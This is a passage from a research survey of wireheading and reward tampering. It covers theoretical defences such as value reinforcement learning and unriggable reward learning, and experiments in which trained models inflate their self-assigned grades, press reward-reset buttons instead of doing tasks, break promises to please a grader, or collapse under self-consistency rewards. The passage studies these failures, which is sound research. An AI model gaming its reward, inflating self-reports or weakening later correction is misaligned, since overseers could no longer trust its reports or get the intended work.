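The function can detect that the robot draped a cloth over the lens at step 40 and give the spotless pictures after that a score of 0. Everitt and colleagues show that whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, there is a function of this kind that avoids the problem. It rewards the agent only while the agent follows that policy. In one of their grids, it would reward a step up, a step to the right and then standing still. Their proof is sound but of little practical use, since anyone who knew the right policy could program it directly. A practical function would have to detect success without prescribing the route, and also detect tricks that its author never thought of. It would also need current-reward-function optimisation, because it can't penalise the agent after the agent has replaced it.

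Hibbard's alternative is to score what the agent believes about the world. Covering the camera does not make the robot believe that the toys have gone, so the score stays low. But the beliefs are hard to read, because training can change how the agent's internal model stores them. If the model stores "90% sure the floor is clear" as (0.9, 0.1) today and as (0.1, 0.9) after further training, a fixed reward function will start rewarding the opposite of what it rewarded before.

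In value learning, another of Dewey's proposals, the agent has to learn the right utility function, so it assigns probabilities to several candidates. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* uses reward as the evidence. A high reward in some state raises the probability of the candidates that value that state highly, but the agent can fake this evidence by tampering with its reward.

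The paper's example is a chess agent with two candidate utility functions. A lost game is worth −1 under u₁, which has probability 2/3, and +1 under u₂, which has probability 1/3. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. Suppose the agent can lose on purpose and jam its reward sensor at 1. A reward of 1 in a lost position fits only u₂, so the agent expects to become certain that losing is good. It values this plan at 1 and the neutral position at 0, so it cheats. Without some further restriction, this kind of agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser would.

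The restriction compares two predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will read r in state s. C(r | s) is the combined probability of the candidates under which s is really worth r. The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s the action might lead to. With the sensor jamming at 1 in a lost game, B is 1 but C is only 1/3, so the rule forbids the plan. Losing with an honest sensor is allowed, but it is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

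Under this rule, the value of an action *a* reduces to

V(*a*) = Σ B(s | *a*) · C(u) · u(s)

with the sum running over states s and candidates u. The sensor reading r has dropped out of the formula, so the agent gains nothing by manipulating it. The appeal of the rule is that nobody has to list the ways of tampering with a sensor. It only compares the agent's own predictions.

The test doesn't catch every faulty sensor. One stuck at 0 passes in the neutral position, because both candidates give 0 there, though the agent has no reason to jam it that way. The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward. It also requires the two predictions to agree whenever the sensor works properly, and the designer must find a way to ensure this. In a toy experiment with ten candidate functions, knowing two states where the sensor worked properly was enough to make the predictions agree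 in these cases. The ordinary agent in that experiment always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at the maximum of 3. Under most settings, the rule allowed the restricted agent to choose only states where the sensor worked properly.

### When the agent is still learning what to want

The chess agent went wrong by steering what it would learn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this danger in agents that learn a reward function while trying to maximise it. Its running example is a child choosing between two careers by asking a parent. Either parent gives a definite answer, "banker" or "doctor", which determines the child's reward function. The banker function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function gives 1, because becoming a banker is easier.

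Let P(R | h) be the probability that the learning process gives to reward function R after a complete history h, and let μ (mu) stand for a possible environment. The process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule P(R | μ) for which

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

with the sum running over environments. The environment settles which reward function is right, and the history only helps the agent find out which environment it is in.

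A weaker property is that the process is unriggable. Here the agent's policy can't change the average reward function it expects to end up with. Formally,

Σ P(h | π) · P(R | h) · R

summed over histories and reward functions, is the same for every policy π, and this has to hold from every point the agent might have reached. If some policy shifts the average, the process is riggable.

The same child can be in any of these situations, depending on what the parents would answer:

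| What the child expects | Learning process | What asking does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The parents agree, with either answer equally likely | uninfluenceable | reveals a fact |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | unriggable, but influenceable | picks a coin, with the same odds |
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | riggable | picks the career |

Suppose that, in the riggable case, asking the mother now loses the child 1 point. The child can ask her, become a banker and get 10 − 1 = 9, or ask the father, become a doctor and get 1, so it asks the mother. Yet whichever reward function is used to judge the choice, asking the father would have been 1 point better. Under the banker function, the child could have asked him and become a banker for 10 instead of 9, and under the doctor function, it could have asked him and become a doctor for 1 instead of 0. The child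 gives up that point to control which function it gets. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to this kind of certain loss.

An agent can also avoid learning its reward function. In a grid version, the agent starts between a pile of money, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent knows that both parents would say "doctor" if asked, but until it asks, its reward function remains an even mixture of the banker and doctor functions. It therefore asks nobody and takes the money, which earns 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 under the mixture. Under the correct doctor function, it earns −0.1 when it could have earned 0.9.

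An agent may still want to rewrite its reward even if the process that sets the reward is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing a chess game deliberately is much easier than winning one.

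Armstrong and colleagues suggest using a counterfactual to make any such process uninfluenceable. If people tell an agent to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't change what was written. If they tell it to maximise whatever reward will be written in the envelope in an hour, it can write the reward itself. They can prevent this by telling it to maximise the reward that would have been written there in an hour if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but what it writes is no longer evidence about its goal.

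This removes the agent's incentive to influence the answer, but not its incentive to get the answer quickly. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent eager to learn what its user wants might forcefully interrogate the user.

### What if the goals have to be new?

An agent that invents its own goals can normally decide for itself what it is rewarded for. All the defences above rely on something that existed before the agent started choosing. The realistic agent relies on its original utility function, and value reinforcement learning starts with probabilities over a given set of candidate utility functions. Everitt and colleagues assume "a fixed, intended task" and leave the incentives that arise from intrinsic objectives to future work. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that uninfluenceable learning requires "that much be sorted out rigorously in advance".

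Suppose the robot judges each new goal by its present one, which is a tidy room. It rejects both `return 1` and "learn to juggle", because a robot with either goal would stop tidying. It would accept "carry the laundry out", since that helps to clear the floor. The 2016 theorem allows an agent to adopt a new goal only if the resulting behaviour is as good by the old standard, so the robot can invent goals that help it tidy the room but none that compete with tidying. That may be all an engineer wants, but it isn't open-ended learning, because the test that prevents wireheading also rejects valuable goals that compete with the present one.

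The TI-ignoring robot has the opposite problem. It doesn't resist new goals, but it also doesn't prefer a juggling goal to `return 1`, so whatever supplies its goals has to tell the two apart.

A more promising arrangement is to give the robot a lasting aim, such as "acquire skills", and make juggling and tidying temporary goals that serve it. Current-reward-function optimisation would then protect the lasting aim while the temporary goals change, and the robot would reject `return 1` because it would learn no skill from it. People would also have less work, because they would write and defend a single fixed standard instead of a reward program for every goal.

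But the present standard can itself be flawed. Suppose the robot measures its learning by the scores its own reward programs give it. It can write a program that returns 0.1 today, 0.2 tomorrow and 0.3 the day after, whatever happens in the room, and the standard will count this as steady progress. A theorem about self-modification doesn't prevent this, because the robot is applying its standard faithfully, without changing it. Everitt and colleagues concede the general point, writing that such safety is "of little consolation if the original utility function is bad".

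The standard may also fall outside the theorems, which assume that a reward function scores what happens in the world, regardless of which reward function the agent adopts next. A standard such as "adopt goals unlike your earlier ones" scores the choice of the next reward function. A safer standard would score what the robot can do afterwards, for instance on a juggling test. This would satisfy the assumption, but someone other than the robot would have to supply the test.

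If the agent can improve the standard too, something has to judge those improvements. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) considers agents that control which changes to themselves they accept. It argues that such an agent can keep up its short-term performance while weakening the effect of any later correction, but it does not estimate how often this would happen. Lenat had stopped the regress in Eurisko with a small core of code that the program could not modify.

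Value learning is another option. Whether people would find a goal worthwhile could be a fact even if nobody has thought of the goal yet. The agent could then invent candidate goals freely and try to discover whether people would find them worthwhile. This seems the best way to combine the defences with open-ended learning, but it depends heavily on the initial probabilities. A candidate that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so the designer has to describe in advance a set wide enough to contain goals that nobody has foreseen.

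A designer could also draw each goal at random from a generator whose odds the agent can't affect. That makes the process unriggable, but it also rules out matching the goals to the agent's ability, which is one of the main reasons for letting a system set its own tasks. If failure leads to easier goals, the agent can fail on purpose to get them. Suppose success gives a reward of 1 and leads to hard goals worth 0.5 per step, while failure gives 0 and leads to easy goals worth 0.9 per step. With γ at 0.9, succeeding is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 and failing is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for "almost unriggable" compromises that are easier to adjust while the agent is running, but they do not construct one.

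Most current systems also learn differently from all these designs. The realistic agent is safe because it uses its present function to judge a change before making it. When a model trains on rewards from its own program, the training includes no check that the program fits the model's earlier goals.

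## Do trained systems take the reward they can give themselves?

The dominance lemma and the delusion box describe agents that work out which behaviour earns the most reward and then do it. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning need not do either. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes this objection and argues that wireheading was never a likely result of training, unless someone can explain why training would make an agent care about reward.

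### What reward does to a policy

Turner has in mind policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, two common training algorithms. After an attempt, such a method adjusts the policy π by roughly

change in π ∝ (r − b) · ∇ log π(a)

Here r is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average of recent rewards, and the last term is the adjustment that would make the chosen action, a, more likely. The policy doesn't receive r as an input, and the formula doesn't require it to represent or want reward.

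Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting trash in a can. When the reward arrives, the robot's network is presumably processing trash and cans, so training strengthens the routines that deal with them. The robot may later learn that the button causes the reward, but training has given it no reason to press the button itself. It may even have a reason not to, since a robot that wants the trash put away can predict that rewarding itself for pressing buttons would make it neglect the trash. The realistic agent reasons the same way, but Turner expects this reasoning to emerge from training without anyone designing it.

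The proofs that reinforcement learning finds the best policy typically assume that the agent tries every action. Turner replies that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. If a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of tampering with its reward on each attempt, and training lasts 50,000 attempts, there is a 95% chance that it never tampers and so is never rewarded for tampering.

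Turner thinks training can select for high reward without producing agents that want it. Some people argue that such agents must want reward, but the same argument would imply that they want anything that coincides with reward during training. If an agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects for reaching the goal and approaching red things as strongly as it selects for getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and most people don't organise their lives around that.

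This predicts that training won't lead to tampering the agent never tries, but not that agents will leave an easily reached button alone. Turner accepts that a robot that bumped into the button while exploring would become more likely to press it again, and he advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do. Developers can't follow this advice with a model that grades itself, because the model has to give a grade in every round of training. On Turner's account, its grades should therefore rise, whether or not it wants reward or knows where reward comes from.

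### Grades that count and grades that don't

Denison and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models trained on tasks with exploitable scoring could then tamper with their own reward. Africa and Ting used a self-grading experiment to isolate the simpler question of what happens to a model's grades when they start to determine its reward.

They trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with about 8 and 7 billion parameters. The models had to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, or summarise news articles in one sentence. A run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. Africa and Ting used REINFORCE and compared three conditions:

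| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What determines the reward? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | no | an outside score |
| Honest | yes | an outside score |
| Selfgrade | yes | the model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions use the same prompts, and in both the model writes an answer and then grades it. So if grades rise more in Selfgrade, the cause must be the link between grade and reward.

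On summaries, reward in the Selfgrade condition approached 1 while accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under outside grading. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. It was 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews.

The paper attributes the difference between tasks to ambiguity, because it is harder to say what makes a summary good than whether a review is positive. That may be right, but the task also limits how large inflation can get. A model that gives itself full marks and classifies 80% of reviews correctly has an inflation of 0.20, the most it can have at that accuracy. A model that writes poor summaries can inflate its reward much more. So the figures show that self-graded reward stops tracking accuracy, but are weaker evidence that ambiguity explains the difference between tasks.

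A model's self-assigned grades can rise without the model scheming to raise them. Suppose a model gives itself 0.6 half the time and 0.8 half the time, with a baseline of 0.7. Training makes the 0.8 more likely because it is above the baseline, and the 0.6 less likely because it is below. As the baseline climbs towards 0.8, training reinforces an occasional 0.9 in the same way, and so on up to 1. In a LessWrong post about the paper, its authors call wireheading "the correct solution" to the optimisation problem they had posed, and say they wouldn't describe it as a failure to learn.

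Unusually, Mistral learned to do arithmetic even though it inflated its grades. It reached an accuracy of about 0.75, although the reward never depended on whether a sum was right. One possible explanation is that the model was already more confident about correct sums and graded them higher. Training would then have favoured correct sums until the grades stopped varying. The same mechanism would improve summaries much less if the model couldn't tell its good ones from its bad ones.

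This help can't last, because the baseline catches up with a constant reward. On the usual reading of Africa and Ting's settings, the baseline keeps nine-tenths of its old value each round. If it stands at 0.6 when the grades reach 1, the factor r − b falls from 0.4 to about 0.14 after ten more rounds and to about 0.05 after twenty. A commenter on the post noticed that Llama's arithmetic seemed to improve at the end of its run and asked what would happen if training continued. One author replied that the improvement was within wide error bands, and guessed that the pressure on the grades would vanish and leave only whatever came from the answers. But the answer and the grade share the factor r − b in this set-up, so learning about answers should fade too.

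The published figures also depend on the version of the paper. The numbers above come from the current one, and another version reports much milder results on summaries:

| Summaries | Current version | Other version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, Selfgrade | about 0.05 | around 0.5 |
| Grade inflation, Selfgrade | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Grade inflation, Honest | 0.55 | between −0.02 and 0.03 |

In both versions, reward saturates near 1 in the Selfgrade condition. The link to reward also adds a roughly similar amount of inflation, with a gap between Selfgrade and Honest of 0.37 in one version and about 0.4 in the other. The versions differ on how honest the models are when their grades don't affect reward, which matters for the remedy.

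The paper doesn't report how many times each run was repeated. Africa and Ting note that larger models might not inflate their grades, or might do it more subtly. The other version of the paper treats Llama's stronger inflation as evidence that the problem grows with scale, but the two models are nearly the same size and come from different companies, so comparing them can't show that.

### What decoupling the grade fixes

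Africa and Ting recommend decoupling, which means letting a model evaluate itself but computing its reward from something else. This removes the incentive to inflate, and the formula shows why. For a given answer y, the outside score r is the same whatever grade g the model attaches. Averaged over the grades it might give, the pressure on the grade is

Σ π(g | y) · (r − b) · ∇ log π(g | y) = (r − b) · ∇ Σ π(g | y) = 0

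because the probabilities of all possible grades always add up to 1. In the Selfgrade condition r is g itself, so it can't come out of the sum, and the pressure points towards higher grades.

The zero also means that nothing corrects a model that was already overconfident. This would explain the inflation of 0.55 on summaries in the Honest condition, where the reward favoured neither inflated nor accurate grades. "Honest" is therefore a slightly misleading name. To make the grades accurate, a trainer would have to penalise the gap between grade and outside score, but a trainer with enough outside scores to do this may not need the model's grades.

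The main practical limit of decoupling is that it needs an outside score, while self-evaluation is attractive because it could supply rewards where no such score exists. In the post, the authors say they don't consider self-graded training a huge concern at present, since people usually curate self-evaluation data before training on it. They worry more about future systems that learn continuously without supervision. They also warn that a model aware of its situation might inflate its grades even if they don't affect its reward, for instance to influence whether its developers deploy it.

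Having another model do the grading may not count as decoupling. A commenter suggested that Llama and Mistral grade each other, but the author expected grades to inflate anyway, with the signal returning to each model through the other.

### A reward with a ceiling

Self-grading is an extreme case because the model earns the most reward by giving itself full marks, and good work adds nothing. A designer might instead limit the reward an agent can get by tampering, so that doing the task always earns more. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Chase Metoyer tested whether such a limit protects a standard learner.

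The agents were small neural networks, trained with PPO in two grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent gets a reward close to 1 for solving the task quickly and a smaller reward for solving it slowly.

The agent also has three "needs", to explore, to grasp things and to open things. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step and falls when the agent sees a new view, picks something up or opens a door. The squares of the needs add up to a quantity called the drive, D, and the agent earns reward whenever the drive falls:

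r_t = D_t − D_(t+1)

It loses reward whenever the drive rises. Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_(T−1) − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

This kind of cancellation is called telescoping. The drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and can't go below 0, so no behaviour can earn more than 0.75 from the needs in total. With discounting, the sum becomes

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(T−2)·D_(T−1)) − γ^(T−1)·D_T

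Everything after D₀ is subtracted and none of it can be negative, so the cap still holds.

In half of the comparison, Metoyer let the agent tamper by making one of its seven actions, which normally does nothing, reset all three needs to 0. Using this action at the start of an episode earns the whole 0.75 at once. After that, it can only recover what the agent has lost since the last reset. If the needs grow by 1/160 per step, each reaches 0.1 after 16 steps. The agent loses 0.03 over those steps, and another reset returns exactly 0.03.

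An ideal maximiser would therefore press the button and then solve the task as well. Metoyer confirmed this on 200 layouts of each grid world. An agent that doesn't solve the task can't earn more than 0.75, however often it presses. A route that presses once or twice and then solves was worth at least 1.46 on every layout, with γ at 0.99. The agents did something else:

| Task, growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved with the reset | Solved without it |
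| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoorKey, 1/160 | on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/160 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160 | on | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Normalisation is a common setting that rescales each batch of updates to a standard size. In DoorKey overall, 2 of 80 training runs solved the task with the reset available, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

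In DoorKey with normalisation on, agents trained on the task reward alone solved the task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding needs that grew by 1/160 per step raised this to 20. Adding the reset as well, which let the agents satisfy those needs themselves, lowered it to 1, fewer than with no needs at all.

### Why the learners failed

The agents' choices stayed close to random throughout, and they did not press the reset button constantly, as Olds's rats pressed their lever. When the needs grew slowly, the agents pressed the button on 6% or 10% of steps, depending on normalisation. When the needs grew faster, they pressed it on 27% or 19%. An agent choosing at random among seven actions would press it on 14%. The agents picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14–17% of them, and they wandered until time was nearly up.

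Metoyer suggests an explanation he has not tested. An agent acting at random presses the button about 91 times in a 640-step episode, which keeps its needs low and probably earns most of the 0.75 without any learning. The agent can then learn little from its needs except when to press. Rewards for reaching the goal, which a random agent rarely does, compete with the small, steady rewards from pressing. The records fit this explanation. All but one of the 80 runs reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 of 2 million steps. Of the 77 that reached it and ended up failing, only 7 had partly learned the task before losing it.

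It is debatable whether the trained agents' behavior counts as wireheading. They earned 93–96% of the cap from their needs, largely by resetting them, and in that sense they were satisfied without solving the task. But they never learned the task, so they weren't choosing tampering over it.

A related failure appeared without the reset. When the needs grew quickly, many DoorKey agents ended up repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again, including 18 of 20 at a growth rate of 1/30 per step. This relieved one need while the other two rose, so the agents lost reward overall. None of the KeyCorridor agents ended up doing this.

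The experiment shows that capping the reward from tampering doesn't guarantee that a learner will do the task. It doesn't show how common this failure is, because Metoyer used only two small grid worlds and one learning algorithm, with almost the same settings throughout. Changing how strongly the algorithm encourages random behaviour might have changed the outcome for agents that stayed nearly random. The calculation of the best route also assumes that the agent sees the whole grid, but the trained agents saw only the 7 × 7 squares in front of them.

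### Charging for the reset

A small price on each press restored the task. Metoyer subtracted it from the agent's reward in DoorKey, with needs growing by 1/160 per step and normalisation on:

| Price per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

With a penalty of 0.01 per press, a typical agent pressed about 27 times per episode and lost 0.27, well below the 0.75 it could collect from its needs. With a penalty of 0.1, it would lose 2.7 by pressing as often, so nearly random behaviour would be a clear loss. The agents still learned more slowly than those with no reset, and in 7 of the 20 runs they kept pressing at least once per episode, but all of them solved the task.

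Before the runs, Metoyer wrote down the opposite prediction, that only 3 of 20 would solve the task at a price of 0.1. This was one of 9 hypotheses that failed out of his 23. His formula for how tempting agents would find repeated key-grabbing was wrong in most of the cases he tried. He thought that agents got stuck on the key because they found it before the goal, but starting them next to the goal made no difference. He also expected key-grabbing to spread to KeyCorridor, but it didn't. The main results, that the reset displaces the task and does so in both grid worlds, were among the 14 hypotheses that held up. Most of the failed hypotheses were about why agents behave as they do, so his explanation of the main result deserves some caution too.

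Penalising tampering only works if someone can recognise it. Metoyer knew exactly which action was the reset, and he subtracted the penalty from a part of the reward that the reset couldn't change. An agent that writes its own reward program has no single tampering action to penalise, and a lenient program may look much like a fair one. If the agent also controls the code that subtracts the penalty, it can remove the penalty.

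### What remains of the objection

Neither experiment contradicts Turner. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward over doing the task when it can't have both. The agents in these experiments didn't have to choose. Africa and Ting's models could write a good summary and still give themselves full marks, and Metoyer's agents could press the button and then go for the goal. In both experiments, the agents could tamper from the first step of training and were bound to try it.

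The experiments show that it is less reassuring than it might seem that trained systems aren't ideal maximisers. Metoyer's agents fell short of that ideal, which made the outcome worse, because an ideal maximiser would have solved his tasks. An agent can therefore fail in the way people fear from wireheading without wanting reward at all. For a designer of self-rewarding systems, it seems more useful to ask whether the agent will come across the tampering in training than whether it will want to tamper.

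Turner's critics think he also underestimates how often agents will optimize for reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), a question posted on LessWrong, cites the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The dispute is partly about scope, because a program that searches ahead for high-scoring outcomes does optimize for its score, and Turner had limited his claim mainly to methods without such a search.

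*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) treats the question as open for trained models. An AI might be motivated by reward, by a set of context-specific habits, or by some almost arbitrary long-term goal. Any of these can produce highly rewarded behaviour, so a high reward doesn't show which one the AI has. Training on many different environments may favour reward-seeking, because every environment can strengthen the strategy "work out what gets rewarded here and do it", whereas a routine for dealing with trash is no use in a chess game. A commenter on *Physics of RL* (2026) credits that post with formalizing this intuition, and adds that thinking explicitly about reward might also lead an AI to effective strategies sooner.

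In December 2025 Turner partly revised his position, writing that he had overlooked how much language models learn before reinforcement learning begins. Their earlier training data includes text about reward and about AIs that seek it, so thoughts about reward can occur early in reinforcement learning, which can then strengthen them. He still predicted that ordinary training alone would not turn a model into a reward optimiser.

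*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence so far. A model that serves its developers and one that serves its grader behave identically as long as the developers and the grader agree, so the researchers created a case where they favor different behavior. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

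They applied this to two stages of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Neither had received safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even though OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the opposite each time. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also tended to side with the grader more as training went on. Their preferences changed comparatively little when the documents set users against the leadership and left out the grader.

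This counts against the view that reward only shapes habits, at least for language models. A policy with no representation of its grader couldn't change its behaviour to match new beliefs about what the grader rewards. But Højmark and colleagues measured whether models follow the grader, and didn't give them a chance to replace it. The result doesn't show whether a model that breaks a promise because it thinks the grader rewards doing so would also rewrite the grader, but it is a reason to take that question seriously.

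An agent that writes its own reward programs could come to wirehead in either way. If it has learned what reward is and how to pursue it, it could write `return 1` deliberately. Otherwise, it may never write anything so blatant, but some of its tests will be more lenient than others. If it trains on their scores, the lenient tests will yield more reward and it will write more of them, just as the self-grading models came to give themselves higher marks.

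## Can a model's agreement with itself stand in for the right answer?

A model that grades its own work can give itself full marks whatever it wrote. A less direct way to get a reward from a model is to ask it the same question many times and reward the answers that agree with each other. This method needs no reference answers, which are expensive to produce and become harder to get as models approach the level of the experts who write them.

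Other methods reward confidence, measured by how much probability the model put on the words it wrote, or ask the model to judge whether an answer is correct. Voting works best when problems have short final answers, but two correct programs may look different. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore used confidence to train a model to write code without tests in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*

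### Seven wrong answers against five right ones

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, define a self-consistency reward in which an answer shared by *k* of *n* attempts earns *k*/*n*. They use 16 attempts. Suppose 7 of them agree on a wrong answer, 5 give the right one, and the other 4 all differ:

| Answer | Attempts | Self-consistency reward | Compared with the average | Majority-vote reward |
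| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | 7 | 0.44 | +0.13 | 1 |
| Right | 5 | 0.31 | +0.01 | 0 |
| Each of the others | 1 | 0.06 | −0.24 | 0 |

Training reinforces answers that score above average, so it makes the wrong answer more likely and barely affects the right one. If one of the four attempts that gave other answers switches to the wrong answer, the average score rises to 0.36 and training starts to make the right answer less likely. Once all 16 attempts agree, each scores 1 and the model stops learning.

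The last column shows a harsher and more common version, which gives a reward of 1 to the most popular answer and 0 to every other answer. *JURY-RL* (2026) describes the effect under GRPO, a popular training algorithm that divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. When 15 of 16 attempts agree, each of the 15 gets a score of +0.26 and the other gets −3.9, even if it is the only correct one.

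Still, voting often finds the right answer. A model that is right 40% of the time and scatters its errors widely will nearly always be right by majority vote. *Label-free steering* (2026) gives a bound for the case where the right answer is the model's most likely one. With K possible answers, G attempts, and a lead of Δ (delta) in probability over the runner-up,

P(the vote is wrong) ≤ (K − 1) · exp(−GΔ²/2)

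With five possible answers and a lead of 0.3, the bound is about 22% for 64 attempts and 1.3% for 128. If the most likely answer is wrong, more attempts only make the wrong result more certain.

### How long the gains last

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, on majority votes among 32 attempts per problem. For each of the three problem sets they used, the model's peak accuracy on competitions it had not trained on was roughly double the starting model's. For two of the sets, voting did about as well as training on the real answers.

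The third set, DAPO, has about 17,000 harder problems. Training on votes at first worked as well as training on the real answers. Performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of what training on the real answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed. By step 1,200 the model answered every problem with "1", surrounded by stray words such as "espionage". Its reward jumped as its accuracy fell. Always giving the same answer is an optimal policy for this reward, because the model then always agrees with itself.

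Shafayat and colleagues tried several ways to prevent the collapse. Stopping training early worked, and labels for 1% of the problems were enough to show when to stop. Training on the easiest third of DAPO also avoided collapse for three passes through the data, even when they picked the easy problems by how strongly the votes agreed, which needs no labels. But the reward on those problems soon reached about 0.9, so the model may have had little left to learn from them, useful or harmful. Computing the votes once, from the starting model, and keeping those labels fixed was more stable and performed about as well.

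He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, looked for settings that would avoid the problem altogether. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on DAPO with five different rewards and tuned each one. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Combining all the helpful settings delayed the collapse until around step 1,000.

How the models failed depended on the reward. Majority voting led to a gradual decline, as did self-certainty, which measures how far the model's word probabilities are from uniform. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short responses, since each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Rewards based on average uncertainty per word led to repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict and lower the average.

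Jin and colleagues saw this kind of training fail faster on code. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems with each of four confidence rewards. The best run scored 16.6% on a coding benchmark at step 30, while training on real tests had reached 15.4% by step 100. But by then responses in all four runs had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens (word fragments) to roughly 1,000 or fewer, and accuracy in one run later fell to 9.3%. The models had become more confident in right and wrong solutions alike, so their confidence was a weaker sign of which were right.

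Some of this damage was hard to undo. When Jin and colleagues switched a self-certainty run to real tests at step 50, the model caught up with one trained on tests from the start, but when they switched at step 105, it reached only 12.0% after 40 more steps. Switching late did much less harm with some of the other rewards.

### When confidence tracks correctness

He and colleagues attribute both the gains and the collapse to the model's confidence in its answers before training. Rewarding confidence strengthens the answers the model already favors, which helps if those answers are usually correct and reinforces errors if they aren't.

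For majority voting, they derive this from a standard training objective with a penalty of strength β (beta) for moving away from the current policy. Let *p* be the probability of the majority answer. If each round of training ran all the way to its optimum, the new probability would be

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β) every round. With β = 1, the wrong answer in the example would go from 44% to 68%, then 85%, then 94%. Real training moves only part of the way each round, but in the same direction. As long as the majority answer doesn't change, the model ends up giving it every time. He et al. call this sharpening.

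In one experiment, a model was trained on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. In 22 cases, it just became more confident in its initial answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. It went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

The explanation also fits the differences between models. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps of majority-vote training, while a Qwen model that had already learned from a stronger reasoning model did not collapse at all. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on real answers. This evidence is indirect, because a generally better model might do well in both kinds of training for reasons other than its confidence.

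One of their results is harder to explain this way. They picked 32 problems for which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong, and trained the model with those majority answers as labels. After 100 steps none of the labels was right, yet the model had improved on two mathematics competitions. An account that treats each problem separately can explain how this training entrenches 32 errors, but not why the model gets better at other problems.

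### When wrong votes cancel

All the problems share one set of network parameters, and each training step averages over many problems. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that in a typical step, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the other problems in the batch account for the rest. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, and the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

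A model's agreement with itself can stand in for the right answer if the wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions. Going from 64 to 256 problems quadruples the useful push, which the problems share, but only doubles the combined push from unrelated errors. Wilson and colleagues prove that randomly flipping a fraction ε of the correct rewards shrinks the expected update to (1 − 2ε) of its size without changing its direction. With 30% of the rewards flipped, the expected update still points the right way but is 40% as large.

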